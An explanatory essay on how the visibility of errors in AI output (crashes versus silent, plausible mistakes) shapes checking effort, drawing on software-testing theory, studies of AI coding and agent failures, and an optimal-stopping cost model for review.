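# How the visibility of errors shapes the cost of checking AI output

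## Loud errors, silent errors and what checking means

Checking AI output means finding out whether the text, code, figures or arguments from an artificial intelligence (AI) system are right before somebody relies on them. Some of these systems' mistakes are much harder to find than others. A program with a missing bracket will not run, so the programmer notices within a second, but a legal brief that cites a nonexistent case can get past several careful readers. The effort needed to use AI output safely therefore depends on both how many errors it contains and how easily a person can see them.

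Most of the output in question comes from language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text how to continue a text, one small piece at a time. An agent uses such a model to act as well as to write. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and interacts with its surroundings, for example by creating files, with little or no human oversight. A hallucination is a statement that a model generates without support in its sources or in fact, such as the title of a book that nobody wrote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and training then makes the kind they prefer more likely.

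A *loud error* produces its own signal, such as a crash or a compile error (a message from the program that turns source code into runnable form). A *silent error* produces no signal, so someone must look for it. A *plausible error* is a silent error that looks like correct work to the person reading it. Some silent errors are not plausible. If a table gives a village shop 400 million customers, no warning appears, but anyone who reads that row will notice the error.

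Engineers had terms for much of this long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) separates signaled failures, which come with a warning to the user, from unsignaled ones, and calls an error latent when it is present but no message indicates it. In that literature, "silent failure" instead means that a system delivers nothing at all, which most users would notice fairly soon.

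A *check* is any procedure that can reveal an error, such as compiling code or comparing a text with its source document. A *residual error* is one still present when checking stops.

### The analyst's report

In an invented example, a chain of furniture shops is deciding whether to offer free delivery to all its customers. An analyst asks a language model for a report and within minutes gets a script that forecasts next year's delivery costs, a table of last quarter's costs by region, two citations to research on free delivery, and a recommendation to go ahead. Each of these items contains one error.

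| Item | The error | What the analyst sees | A check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | It asks for a column named "delivery"; the order file has "delivery_cost" and "delivery_charge" | The script stops, with a message that gives the line and the missing column | Running the script |
| Table | £48,100 for the northern region, where the ledger has £41,800 | A tidy table whose rows add up to the printed total | Comparing each cell with the ledger |
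| Citation to an invented article | The article does not exist | Authors, journal, year and page numbers | Searching for the article |
| Citation to a real article | The article found no rise in spending, and the report cites it for one | A genuine reference | Reading the article |
| Recommendation | Customers who chose free delivery spent 20% more, so offering it to everyone would raise spending by 20% | A sensible paragraph | Asking who chose free delivery, and why |

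Only the script's error is loud. The others are silent, and they are plausible to an analyst who reads the report with nothing else open. Checking the table's arithmetic doesn't reveal its error, because the rows (£48,100, £36,500 and £29,400) add up to the stated total of £114,000. The bad step in the recommendation differs from the other errors because no document settles whether it is right. To see the problem, the analyst has to think of the possibility that people who were already going to buy a wardrobe may be the ones who bother to choose free delivery.

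### Visibility depends on the checker and the check

*Visibility* means how easily and how reliably a given checker, using a given check, notices an error. It depends on the checker and the check as well as the error. To the analyst without the ledger, £48,100 looks like any other number, but a bookkeeper who entered £41,800 last week might spot the mistake at a glance. If the firm runs a nightly script that compares reported figures with the ledger and sends a message about any mismatch, the same error is loud. "Loud" and "silent" are shorthand for how visible an error is to the checks that run anyway.

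*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), which draws on incidents in Microsoft's cloud computing service, Azure, centres its definition of gray failure on this relation and calls it differential observability. A fault affects an application while the monitor meant to catch faults registers a healthy system. In one of the paper's examples, the part of a system that answers requests gets stuck, but another part keeps sending a regular signal that the system is running. Customers get no service, and the monitor misses the fault because it checks only for that signal.

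Much the same is true of documents. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) recounts how Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion with fabricated citations in a Manhattan bankruptcy court. Opposing counsel caught the fabrications after the firm's own review missed them. Both sides had the same pages, but opposing counsel presumably had a stronger reason to look up each case, which is a different check from reading the motion to see whether it makes sense.

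*Done Is Not Correct* (2026) changed the check while keeping the work fixed. It tested agents on computer-aided design (CAD), the drawing of mechanical parts in software, and later re-executed and regraded all 519 stored attempts. The new grading turned 18 passes into fails and no fails into passes. It exposed 17 silent failures that the original checks had missed, raising the total from 31 to 48.

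Checks can also stop working without any signal. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents in one personal-assistant agent in daily use. In one of them, 67 automated checks had been executing empty strings for months and so tested nothing. About 70% of the silent failures in this system came to light because a person read the output, while thousands of automated tests kept passing. This share excludes faults that the tests caught at once, because Wu included an incident only if the system had failed for some time while every automated indicator stayed green. Wu and an AI collaborator also classified the incidents themselves, without independent annotators. The figure therefore supports only the modest claim that a person reading the output can see things that a large set of tests does not cover.

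In one of Wu's incidents, an error became harder to see on its way to the reader. A logging bug put a web server's error page into a store of intermediate results, where anyone who opened the store would have seen the error. The language model that wrote a daily digest from that store then generated an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models), and the system sent it to the user as routine news. Wu calls this "fail-plausible".

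### Noticing, locating, understanding, correcting

Checking involves noticing that something is wrong, locating the error, understanding it, and correcting it. People often use "finding a mistake" to mean all four, which are nearly a single step when the mistake is a misspelt word.

When the analyst's script crashes, she notices the error immediately, and the message gives the line, so most of the locating is done too. Understanding the error takes a minute or so, in which she opens the order file and sees that it has no column named "delivery". She can still go wrong when she corrects the script, because one of the two available columns holds what the firm pays its carriers and the other holds what customers pay the firm. If she picks "delivery_charge", the script runs to the end and prints no message but forecasts the wrong quantity, so her correction has replaced a loud error with a silent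 one.

So a loud error guarantees only that people will notice it without having to look. Locating its cause can still go badly wrong. Huang and colleagues describe virtual machines (computers simulated in software) that crash because a storage or network fault has cut them off from their disks. A crash is a very loud error, yet the computing cluster's monitor may report it as a fault in the machine's own software. Huang and colleagues had seen teams blame one another because nobody had clear evidence of the cause.

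Silent errors, by contrast, tend to take longer to find than to fix. Replacing £48,100 with £41,800 takes the analyst a few seconds, and correcting the total takes a little longer. She spends most of her time comparing the cells with the ledger, and most of them match.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured several of these jobs separately in agents. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, by calling tools (outside programs that an agent can operate). Kraishan introduced one fault in most of the 1,920 trials. Three of the four kinds of fault (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) came with an explicit error message. In the fourth, the tool returned a value of the right type and shape but with the wrong content, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3%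 of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool call had succeeded, so some of that 58.8% may reflect general suspicion rather than detection. The rates for the three faults with error messages were within a percentage point of one another, although each fault calls for a different response, which suggests that the agents were reacting to the error message itself.

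Noticing a fault did not guarantee that an agent recovered from it. Agents noticed a missing tool 91.2% of the time but reached the same end state as a fault-free run in only 39.9% of trials, whereas two fault-free runs of the same task agreed 63.3% of the time. Models that deliberate at length before answering noticed faults less often than their standard counterparts (by 9.3 percentage points) and changed their next action more often (by 10.4 points), but recovered at the same rate. One weakness of the measure is that a second model judged noticing from what the agent wrote, so an agent that registered a problem without writing about it counted as having missed it.

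### Severity and frequency are separate matters

Visibility is distinct from *severity*, the harm an error does if it stays. Avižienis and colleagues grade failures from minor to catastrophic by their consequences, whether or not a warning accompanies them. By contrast, Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, catalogue failures in gateways, the software that passes requests from an application to several AI providers, and drop severity as a separate dimension because "severity is almost entirely determined by detectability". They reason that engineers get alerts about loud failures and fix them within hours or days, while silent ones persist and continue to do damage.

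There is something to this, since an error that lasts longer usually costs more. But it is an argument about duration, and duration is only one part of harm. Their own catalogue of five failures includes a loud one in which 100 agents repeated their failed requests in step with each other, overloaded the provider, and lost 25% of the requests for good. In Kraishan's experiment the missing tool, a loud fault, was the only one that clearly lowered recovery. Silent corruption left end states within the ordinary variation between runs. (Kraishan adds a caution here: a wrong value that the agent reads but never writes back does not alter the end state, though it can still end up in what the agent tells the user.)

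In ordinary office work, both loud and silent errors can be serious or trivial. If the analyst's script crashes five minutes before the board meets, the error is loud and serious. A misspelt file name that she fixes on the spot is loud and trivial. A wrong page number in a citation is silent and will probably never hurt anybody. The faulty step in the recommendation is also silent, but it could commit the firm to paying for deliveries year after year.

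A small number of error messages doesn't show that errors are rare, though people often assume it does. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) tested models on writing annotations that let a program called a verifier prove code correct. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, made syntax errors in 27% of its attempts, while Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 4.5 made them in 1%. These figures cover only one kind of loud error on one task, and an annotation with correct syntax can still state the wrong condition. A user who counted only syntax errors would miss this and conclude that the problem had almost vanished.

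Silent errors can also be rare. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a paper on AI hallucinations in Harvard's Misinformation Review, mentions a rate of 0.6% for invented references when researchers asked ChatGPT about scientific topics with a broad, settled consensus. The paper treats this as episodic evidence, and rates vary a good deal by topic. At face value, the figure means about one reference in 170 is invented, so a reader with no other clue has to look up dozens of genuine references to find an invented one.

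### Checking cost and the question of when to stop

Those lookups are the larger part of *checking cost*, the time and money spent looking for errors, including in output that turns out to be correct. In Semafor's *Time well spent?* (2026), a reporter describes asking an AI to organise data in a table and then having to confirm every cell. The correct cells take as long to confirm as the wrong ones. According to a study quoted by the legal trade site Above the Law, the value of an AI model to a law firm is the time and money it saves minus the cost of manually checking its output for accuracy, completeness and relevance.

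It is hard to say how large that deduction is in practice. Semafor also reports a study by Workday, a company that sells business software, in which most workers said AI saved them one to seven hours a week, and nearly 40% of the saved time went on rework. The study counts rewriting, correcting and fact-checking as rework, so the figure combines the fourth job with the first and does not isolate the time spent looking for errors.

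*Repérer les erreurs de l'IA* (Feigh, 2026) defines the verification burden as the time and mental energy spent deciding whether an AI answer is accurate and appropriate. Feigh, a professor of aerospace engineering at Georgia Tech, describes an executive assistant who used AI tools to draft itineraries and briefing notes and found enough problems that she now sets aside time for a thorough check. Feigh says an answer may leave something out or include something wrong or outdated.

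That description helps to explain why a checker does not know when to stop. Each of these defects calls for a different search. The assistant can compare a flight number with the airline's website, but checking each item on the page will not reveal a missing visa requirement, and an out-of-date opening time may still appear in other sources because it was once correct. None of these searches ends with a signal that the errors are gone. The analyst can keep working on the crashing script until the error messages stop, but if she spends an hour on the rest of the report and finds nothing, she cannot tell whether no errors remain or she failed to recognise some.

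In principle, she should keep checking as long as another minute is worth more in avoided losses than that minute of her time. To judge that, she would need to know how many errors are left and how much harm each could do, and she knows neither. In practice, she stops because she reaches a deadline, gets tired or thinks the text reads well, which is no evidence that it is true. Suppose she runs out of time after fixing the script and looking up the invented article. The wrong regional figure, the misattributed article and the bad inference go to the board as residual errors, even though she can truthfully say she checked the report.

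## How a fault in code becomes an error message or a wrong result

Software engineers have spent decades studying why some mistakes in a program produce an error message and others produce a wrong answer. They call the mistake in the source code a *fault* and the incorrect behaviour that someone outside the program could observe a *failure*. Many faults never lead to a failure that anybody notices.

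George Mason University's *Lecture 14 Ch1Revisited* lists four conditions for observing a failure. Execution must reach the faulty line (reachability). The program's state must become incorrect, for example because a stored value is now wrong (infection). The incorrect state must carry through to the output or final state (propagation). Finally, the tester must look at an incorrect part of that output or final state (revealability). These conditions are called the RIPR model, after their initials.

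Du, Palepu and Jones (2024), in *Ripples of a Mutation*, trace reachability, infection and propagation to early work by Morell and Offutt, and credit Li and Offutt with adding revealability. In between, Voas (1992), in *PIE*, turned the idea into a technique for estimating the probabilities that a section of a program executes, that it affects the data state, and that the resulting state affects the output. These estimates help predict whether testing is likely to uncover a fault in that section.

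Since each condition presupposes the one before it, the chance that a test exposes a fault is a product (the bar means "given that"):

P(exposed) = P(reached) × P(infected | reached) × P(propagated | infected) × P(revealed | propagated)

Suppose a faulty line runs in half of all tests and corrupts a value in a tenth of those. The wrong value reaches the output nine times in ten, and the test checks it eight times in ten. A test then exposes the fault 3.6% of the time (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8). If any one of these factors is small enough, the fault will usually stay hidden, even if the others are large.

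### Four faults in a checkout function

Suppose the furniture chain's website takes 10% off the whole order when the order comes to £40 or more. In Python, a correct function for this is short:

```python
def amount_due(prices):
    total = sum(prices)
    if total >= 40:
        total = total * 0.90
    return total
```

A model could get this wrong in several ways. It might leave out a bracket:

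```python
    total = sum(prices
```

Before Python runs a file, its parser works out the file's grammatical structure. Here the parser reports that a bracket was never closed, and none of the file runs. Because the parser reads code without executing it, it would catch the same mistake in a line that rarely runs.

The model might instead call a method that does not exist:

```python
    total = prices.total()
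```

The line is grammatical, so the parser accepts it, but Python lists have no method called "total". A type checker, which compares each operation with the kind of value it applies to, rejects the line without running it, as long as it can determine that "prices" is a list. Many Python programmers don't use a type checker, so they first see an error when the runtime, the software that executes the program, reaches that line and stops.

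A boundary fault is one character shorter than the correct code:

```python
    if total > 40:
```

A 10% discount meant to start at £40 now starts at £41 for orders in whole pounds. The faulty line is valid, its types match, and it never causes a crash. It runs on every order but makes the total wrong only when an order comes to exactly £40, and the customer then pays £40 instead of £36. Tests with orders of £30 and £70 both pass.

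The last fault comes from an example by DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, in which a coding agent applies a discount to individual items over the threshold when the rule concerns the whole cart:

```python
def amount_due(prices):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        if price >= 40:
            price = price * 0.90
        total = total + price
    return total
```

A £50 lamp and a £20 cushion should cost £63 together, but this version charges £65. The lamp alone costs £45 under either version, so a test with a single item passes. A test with both items exposes the fault only if its author worked out £63 from the shop's rule. If a model wrote the test from the same misreading of the rule that caused the fault, the expected total is £65 and the test passes.

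| Fault | Parser | Type checker | Runtime | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing bracket | Stops it | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Invented method | Accepts it | Stops it, if it can tell that "prices" is a list | Stops it when the line runs | Fails if it runs the line |
| Boundary at £40 | Accepts it | Accepts it | Runs normally | Fails only on an order of exactly £40 |
| Discount on the wrong base | Accepts it | Accepts it | Runs normally | Fails only on certain baskets, and only if the expected total is right |

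The discount on the wrong base is the one that can get past everything, including a test that uses exactly the right basket.

### Knowing the right answer

In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. The oracle problem is that most programs have no such procedure readily available.

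An implicit oracle, in Barr and colleagues' terms, detects faults using knowledge that holds for nearly all programs, such as the fact that a crash is almost always a failure. (They allow for exceptions, since a system designed to find crashes may crash on purpose.) When the invented method stops the program, a person can see that something is wrong without knowing anything about furniture or discounts. But £65 is an ordinary amount of money, so a person has to know the rule to see that it is wrong.

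A program can check the output against a formal specification or a trusted earlier version of the code, if either exists. Otherwise a tester has to write down expected values or judge the outputs herself, and Barr and colleagues call this effort the human oracle cost. The effort depends partly on what she has to read. They report work by Afshan and others in which people judged test strings faster and more accurately when the strings resembled natural language.

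Partial oracles can also expose a wrong answer without supplying the right one. One source of them is metamorphic testing, which uses known relationships between outputs. For example, splitting the £50 lamp into a £25 base and a £25 shade should leave the amount due unchanged. The faulty function charges £65 before the split and £70 after it, which exposes the fault even though nobody has calculated the correct amount, £63. The tester still needs to know that the discount applies to the whole order, or she would have no reason to expect the two amounts to agree.

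A test can also have correct expected values but miss a fault because it doesn't check the result that the fault affects. In an example by Du and colleagues, a subscriber with 10 in a wallet pays a monthly fee of 10. The program should cancel the membership only if the wallet balance falls below zero, but a changed comparison makes it cancel at zero as well. The test confirms that the payment succeeded and the wallet is empty, but doesn't check the membership, so it passes even though a paying customer loses access.

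To measure how often a fault's effect disappears at each stage, Du and colleagues made 43,577 small artificial changes of this kind to ten open-source Java projects and ran the projects' own tests, over 1.1 million runs in all. Every run they counted reached the changed code. Depending on the project, the change infected the program's state in 64.3% to 94.1% of runs, and 84.9% to 92.6% of those infections propagated to the test code. How often the tests then failed varied much more. In commons-text, a wrong state reached the test code in about 72% of runs and 67% of all runs failed, while in jline-reader the figures were about 75% and only 22%. The difference is presumably due to how much of the state the tests compare with an expected value. These were artificial faults in mostly human-written projects, and a model's mistakes may propagate differently, but the result suggests that many tests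 run faulty code and pass even though the wrong value is available to them.

Li and Offutt (2014), in *An Empirical Analysis of Test Oracle Strategies for Model-Based Testing*, compared several ways of deciding whether a test had passed, including a "null" strategy that detects only crashes. They concluded that testers should check for more than crashes. But strategies that checked more of the program's state did not always reveal more failures, and they can take more work to design. For testers with little time, they recommended checking invariants, conditions that should hold whenever the program is in a given state.

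### What a stack trace saves

When an error stops a Python program, the runtime prints a stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress with a file name and line number for each. For the invented method, the trace ends at the faulty line, so the programmer locates the fault as soon as she notices it, as the analyst did with her crashing script. But if one function returns an empty value by mistake and a later one crashes on it, the trace ends at the later function, whose code may be correct. She still knows which operation failed and can start from there.

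Now suppose the function that discounts individual items goes live in March, and in late April the finance department notices that discounts are running below forecast. Somebody first has to rule out ordinary explanations, such as a run of small orders, and then recalculate individual orders by hand until one result differs from the amount on the website. The programmers then trace that order's £65 backwards through the code that displayed, stored and calculated it, checking at each point whether the value was already wrong when it arrived. They may have changed some of this code since March, in which case they are not reading the version that charged the customer.

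The boundary fault would take even longer to find, because most of the orders anyone recalculated would be correct. In both cases the firm would also have to identify and refund the customers affected over several weeks.

### Willison's argument and its exceptions

Software developer Simon Willison had often heard from programmers who lost confidence in language models after one invented a method or an entire library. In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (2025), he argues that these are the least harmful hallucinations a model can produce, because they are obvious as soon as anyone runs the code. The programmer can fix the problem or pass the error message back to the model, and agents that run their own code often repair it without help. There is no such test for an invented fact in prose, so the reader needs a critical eye and some skill at checking facts.

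Willison worries about code that runs but does the wrong thing, especially because generated code tends to have good variable names and convincing comments. He says that neither careful review nor a full set of automated tests will prove that code is right, and that programmers have to try it out themselves.

In terms of the RIPR model, a call to an invented method is almost certain to crash if it runs, and an implicit oracle recognizes the crash as a failure. Nearly all the uncertainty is about whether the line runs. So Willison's argument holds as long as somebody runs the line, the error message reaches a person (or an agent that acts on it), and the invented thing really does not exist.

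In a compiled language such as Java or Rust, the compiler checks the method call even if that line never runs. Python normally checks it only when the line runs. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) left interpreted languages out of its study of generated code partly because an undeclared variable that would stop a compiler can appear in them as a runtime error. JavaScript can be even more permissive, since reading an invented property of an existing object returns "undefined" without an error.

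Suppose the invented method sits in a branch that handles refunds on orders paid partly by voucher, and one order in 1,000 takes that branch. A programmer who tries 50 typical orders has about a 95% chance of missing it (0.999 to the power of 50). She would need to try roughly 3,000 orders for a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. Willison more or less concedes the point when he writes that he has come to regret almost every time he assumed code worked without running it, and gives a rarely hit branch as an example. Writing a test for that branch takes far less work than trying thousands of orders, but somebody has to think of writing it.

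Code can also keep an error message from reaching the user. In tests up to November 2025, DAPLab built more than 15 applications with five AI coding tools and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns, one of which was code that catches an error and continues running. In a journal application, a request for an AI summary failed, and the generated code recorded the error in a developer console while the user's screen kept showing "Generating…". In another example, the agent had used a placeholder for the access key to an outside service. The request failed, and the user received a stock sentence about having had a good day instead of a summary.

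DAPLab overstates the contrast between these silent bugs and traditional ones, which it describes as visible. Programmers were writing boundary faults long before language models, and DAPLab does not say how common each pattern was. The examples still show that the check Willison describes as free works only as well as the generated code handles errors.

Invented package names are another exception. A package is ready-made code that programmers install from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. If a model recommends a package that does not exist, the installation fails with an error, as Willison would predict. But anyone can try to register the missing name. If they succeed, the same command works, and the programmer's computer may run whatever the new owner uploaded. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting. Looking the name up first doesn't solve the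 problem. Joseph Spracklen, who led a large study of invented packages, says in *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, a Communications of the ACM article, that once an attacker publishes a package, it is on the master list too.

Spracklen's team tested models from 2023 and 2024 and found that, on average, 5.2% of package references from commercial models and 21.7% from open-source models were to packages that did not exist. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five newer models the same prompts and found rates between 3.6% and 5.0%. The one openly downloadable model had a rate similar to the others'. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several AI providers, although registry rules prevent outsiders from registering some of the names.

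Churilov then found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names, or roughly 1%, within about six months. He did not inspect most of these packages, and researchers and defenders register names too, but at least one had contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. So for about 99 in 100 invented names, installation would still have failed with an error. Willison is right about what usually happens, but his claim that the whole class is the least dangerous is less convincing, because in the remaining cases an attacker's code could run on the programmer's machine without any error.

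### Krycho's reply and the mix of errors in generated code

Chris Krycho, another software developer, replied to Willison the following week in *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly* (Krycho, 2025). Krycho agrees that invented methods are the least dangerous mistakes, but thinks this is all the more reason to take them seriously. A tool could check, without running the program, whether a method exists. Krycho argues that a model that gets this wrong will certainly get subtler things wrong too, so a programmer who loses confidence in it at the first invented method is reacting sensibly.

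The two positions are compatible because Willison ranks errors by the harm they do, while Krycho treats one error as evidence about others. A crash that takes a minute to fix might still be a good reason to spend an hour checking the rest of the code. But "certainly" is too strong, because a loud error points to silent ones only to the extent that they have a common cause. A model that has little information about a library will probably call some methods that don't exist and misuse others that do. A model that tends to omit import lines, which tell the compiler where to find outside code, may still calculate discounts correctly.

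Nogueira and colleagues collected 86,726 programs with compile or runtime errors, which seven models had written for programming-contest problems in C, C++, Java and Rust. With the standard prompt, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash produced 571 compile errors in C++ and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini produced 347. But 532 of Gemini's errors were missing imports, compared with 198 of GPT-4.1-mini's. Without those, Gemini made 39 errors and GPT-4.1-mini made 149, so a programmer who used the total to predict even the other compile errors would have ranked these two models in the wrong order.

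Some evidence supports Krycho's view that a program with an obvious mistake tends to have others. Most of the models received feedback on failed programs and had up to two more attempts. For six of ten kinds of compile error, only 12.4% to 15.4% of cases ended with a program that passed every test. For undeclared variables, the figure was 5.3%. This evidence is weak because the unsuccessful cases include programs that still had the original compile error.

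Of the 86,726 programs, 52,669 (61%) failed to compile and 34,057 compiled but hit an error when they ran. Rust had about twice as many compile failures as runtime failures (23,416 against 11,038), while in Java runtime failures were slightly more common (8,279 against 6,996). Nogueira and colleagues attribute Rust's many compile failures to its stricter compiler, which stops some faults that other languages would let through. That can't be the whole explanation, since Rust also had the most runtime failures of the four languages. The study appeared in August 2026, but its models date from 2024 and 2025 and worked without the tools a current coding agent would have.

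*LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined code that six older models, of the GPT-3.5 generation, wrote for 230 tasks from real Python projects. The most common problem in every model was a conflict with the task's requirements, such as wrong or missing functionality. Mistakes about libraries and conflicts with the surrounding project were less common. Many of the conflicts with requirements would not produce an error message, but the category also covers security, performance and style, so it is not a count of wrong results.

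Neither study gives the share of generated programs that compile, run to the end and return a wrong answer. Nogueira and colleagues deliberately left out wrong outputs. They explain that compile and runtime errors come with a diagnostic message that can be sorted in bulk, while classifying a wrong output requires reasoning about what the program was supposed to do.

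## How detectability sets checking effort and leftover risk

A short cost model shows how the best time to stop checking depends on the cost of a missed error and how easily the reviewer can find errors.

### The best time to stop

Suppose an AI-written report contains an error with probability p, a missed error costs L, and the reviewer's time costs c per minute. For simplicity, a report contains at most one error, and finding it counts as correcting it. The *finding rate*, λ, is the chance per minute of finding an error that is present and not yet found. If λ is constant, the chance that the reviewer has still not found the error after t minutes is e^(−λt). The *detection probability*, D, is the share of errors that a t-minute review finds, so D = 1 − e^(−λt).

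The expected cost of one report is then

ct + pLe^(−λt)

The first term is the cost of her time. The second is the *residual risk*, the expected loss from errors still present when she stops. Another minute costs c and lowers the residual risk by about λpLe^(−λt), so she should continue as long as that reduction is larger than c. This gives a best stopping time of

t* = ln(λpL/c) / λ

provided that λpL is greater than c. If it isn't, even the first minute, which is the most productive one, costs at least as much as it saves, and she shouldn't check at all.

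Whenever some checking is worthwhile, the residual risk at the best stopping time is c/λ, which doesn't depend on p or L. If the loss from an error doubles, the reviewer checks for longer but stops at the same residual risk.

Take p = 0.05, L = $2,000 and c = $1. Without any review, each report carries an expected loss of $100.

| Finding rate λ | Average time to find an error that is present | Best review time | Share of errors found | Residual risk | Review cost plus residual risk |
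|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 min | 7.8 min | 98% | $2 | $10 |
| 0.05 | 20 min | 32 min | 80% | $20 | $52 |
| 0.027 | 37 min | 37 min | 63% | $37 | $74 |
| 0.015 | 67 min | 27 min | 33% | $67 | $94 |
| 0.01 | 100 min | 0 min | 0% | $100 | $100 |

As errors get harder to find, the best review at first gets longer. It peaks at about 37 minutes, when λ is near 0.027, and then gets shorter because the reviewer finds so little per minute. When λ is 0.01, the reviewer does best not to check at all, and the firm bears the full $100 expected loss. Residual risk rises with each row of the table. In general, the longest optimal review costs pL/e, or about 37% of the loss the firm would expect without checking.

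A manager therefore can't tell from a short review time alone whether errors are easy or nearly impossible to find. At λ = 0.011, the best review takes just under nine minutes, hardly longer than at λ = 0.5, but it leaves $91 of risk instead of $2.

*How can we tell good AI from bad?*, a Financial Times column reprinted in The Straits Times, identifies the same problem area without algebra, namely work that is hard for people to judge and expensive to get wrong. It also mentions doing the job without AI, an option the model omits. Suppose the AI report saves $90 worth of somebody's time, and ignore any errors that person would have made. At λ = 0.05, the report is worth using because errors and review together cost $52. At λ = 0.01, they cost $100, and the firm would do better to write the report itself.

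### What 100 reports cost

An obvious error takes time only when it occurs. If 5 reports in 100 come with a script that crashes, and each crash takes ten minutes to fix, the firm spends 50 minutes fixing them and no time on the other 95.

The firm has to spend review time on every report to catch silent errors. At λ = 0.05, the reviewer spends about 32 minutes on each of the 100 reports, or nearly 54 hours in total. She finds four of the five errors, at about 805 minutes of review per error found, and the one she misses costs $2,000. The review is still worth doing, because time and losses together cost about $5,200, compared with $10,000 if nobody checks.

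The 805 minutes is an average, so it makes further checking look more worthwhile than it is. In the last minute of each review, she finds errors at a rate of about one per 2,000 minutes. Those minutes cost $2,000, the same as an error, so she has no reason to continue.

A more accurate AI can leave the residual risk unchanged, because the firm spends less time checking its output. At λ = 0.05, if the error rate falls from 5% to 2%, the best review time falls from 32 minutes to 14, and the residual risk stays at $20. If the error rate falls to 1%, review is no longer worthwhile, and the residual risk is still $20. The firm's total cost per report falls from $52 to $34 and then to $20, entirely because it spends less time checking.

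The reviewer finds nothing in most reports, and she may want to know how far to trust those. The chance that such a report is wrong is

p(1 − D) / (1 − pD)

The numerator is the chance that a report contains an error she missed, and the denominator is the chance that she finds nothing, whether or not there is an error. At λ = 0.05 the ratio is about 1%, down from 5% before the review. At λ = 0.5 it is about 0.1%, after a review a quarter as long.

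### Lost objects, misprints and fish

Mathematicians worked out stopping rules of this kind decades ago for other problems. Ferguson (1994) observes in *A Poisson Fishing Model* that one result recurs in papers on proofreading, auditing, foraging and search. Authors in one area have often derived it again without knowing of the work in the others.

The usual question in search theory is how long to look for an object that may not be there. Tatsuno and Kisi (1982), in *ILA Stopping Rules for a Search with Uncertain Sensor Capability*, used the same exponential formula for detection. Their searcher stops when the chance that the object is present, times the finding rate, times the object's value, no longer exceeds the cost of searching. For the report with λ = 0.05, this rule means stopping after 33 minutes, when the chance of an error has fallen to 1%, compared with 32 minutes under the cost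 formula above. The results differ because Tatsuno and Kisi's searcher stops as soon as she finds the object, whereas the cost formula includes the time for the full review even if she finds the error early.

Search theory also has advice on where to look first. In *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, somebody has hidden an object in one of several boxes. For each box, the searcher multiplies the chance that the object is there by the chance that a look would find it, and divides by the cost of looking. If the reward is the same for every box, she should either search the box with the highest result or stop. Suppose 5% of an AI report's references are invented and 10% are real but misattributed. Looking up a reference takes a minute and almost always exposes an invented one, while reading the article takes half an hour and exposes nine misattributions in ten. The lookup scores about 0.05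 and the reading 0.003, so the lookup comes first, although misattribution is twice as common. (The rule assumes a single hidden object, and a report may of course contain several errors.)

The ranking changes as the search goes on. In *Optimal Search and Stop in Continuous Search Process* (Iida, 1984), the searcher can divide her time among boxes as finely as she likes. Each fruitless minute in one box lowers the chance that the object is there, so after a while she should start splitting her time between that box and the next-best one.

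Proofreading is closer to checking AI output, because a manuscript can contain many errors and the reader doesn't know how many. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter, recommends stopping when the number of misprints you expect to find on the next reading is no more than the cost of a reading divided by the cost of a missed misprint. Suppose a manuscript has ten misprints on average, each reading catches 60% of those left, a reading costs $20 and a missed misprint costs $50. The proofreader should then stop when the next reading is expected to find 0.4 misprints or fewer. The first reading should find 6 misprints, the second 2.4, the third 0.96 and the fourth 0.38, so the proofreader should stop after three.

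The rule is optimal as long as the number of misprints the proofreader can expect to find falls with each reading, however many she has already found. That holds when the number of misprints follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for a count of rare, independent events) with a known average. In that case, she should set the number of readings in advance. If she finds 15 misprints on the first reading instead of 6, she should still do three readings, because the number she finds is independent of the number that remain.

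This conclusion is hard to believe of a real manuscript, and it depends on knowing the average number of misprints beforehand. A proofreader who was unsure of the average would take 15 misprints as a sign of a careless typist and expect more. The conclusion also changes with the distribution. In *Stopping rules for proofreading*, Ferguson and Hardwick (1989) obtained a fixed number of readings for the Poisson model. They also treated a binomial model, which limits the number of places where a misprint could be, so each misprint found leaves fewer places for the rest.

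The same textbook chapter includes a fishing problem in which an angler knows how many fish are in a lake, and each fish takes an exponentially distributed time to catch, with rate λ. If a fish is worth $1 and fishing costs c per unit of time, she should stop when the number left is at most c/λ. The residual risk in the report model has the same expression. In both cases, the search stops when finding another item would take too long to be worthwhile.

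### When the finding rate is a guess

These rules assume that the reviewer knows λ, and she usually doesn't. If she thinks it is 0.5 when it is really 0.05, she stops after 7.8 minutes, finds about a third of the errors, and leaves $68 of risk. If she makes the opposite mistake, she spends 24 minutes longer on each report than necessary. The two mistakes cost about the same, $23 and $22 per report. But the wasted time appears on her timesheet straight away, while the missed errors cost nothing until somebody relies on them.

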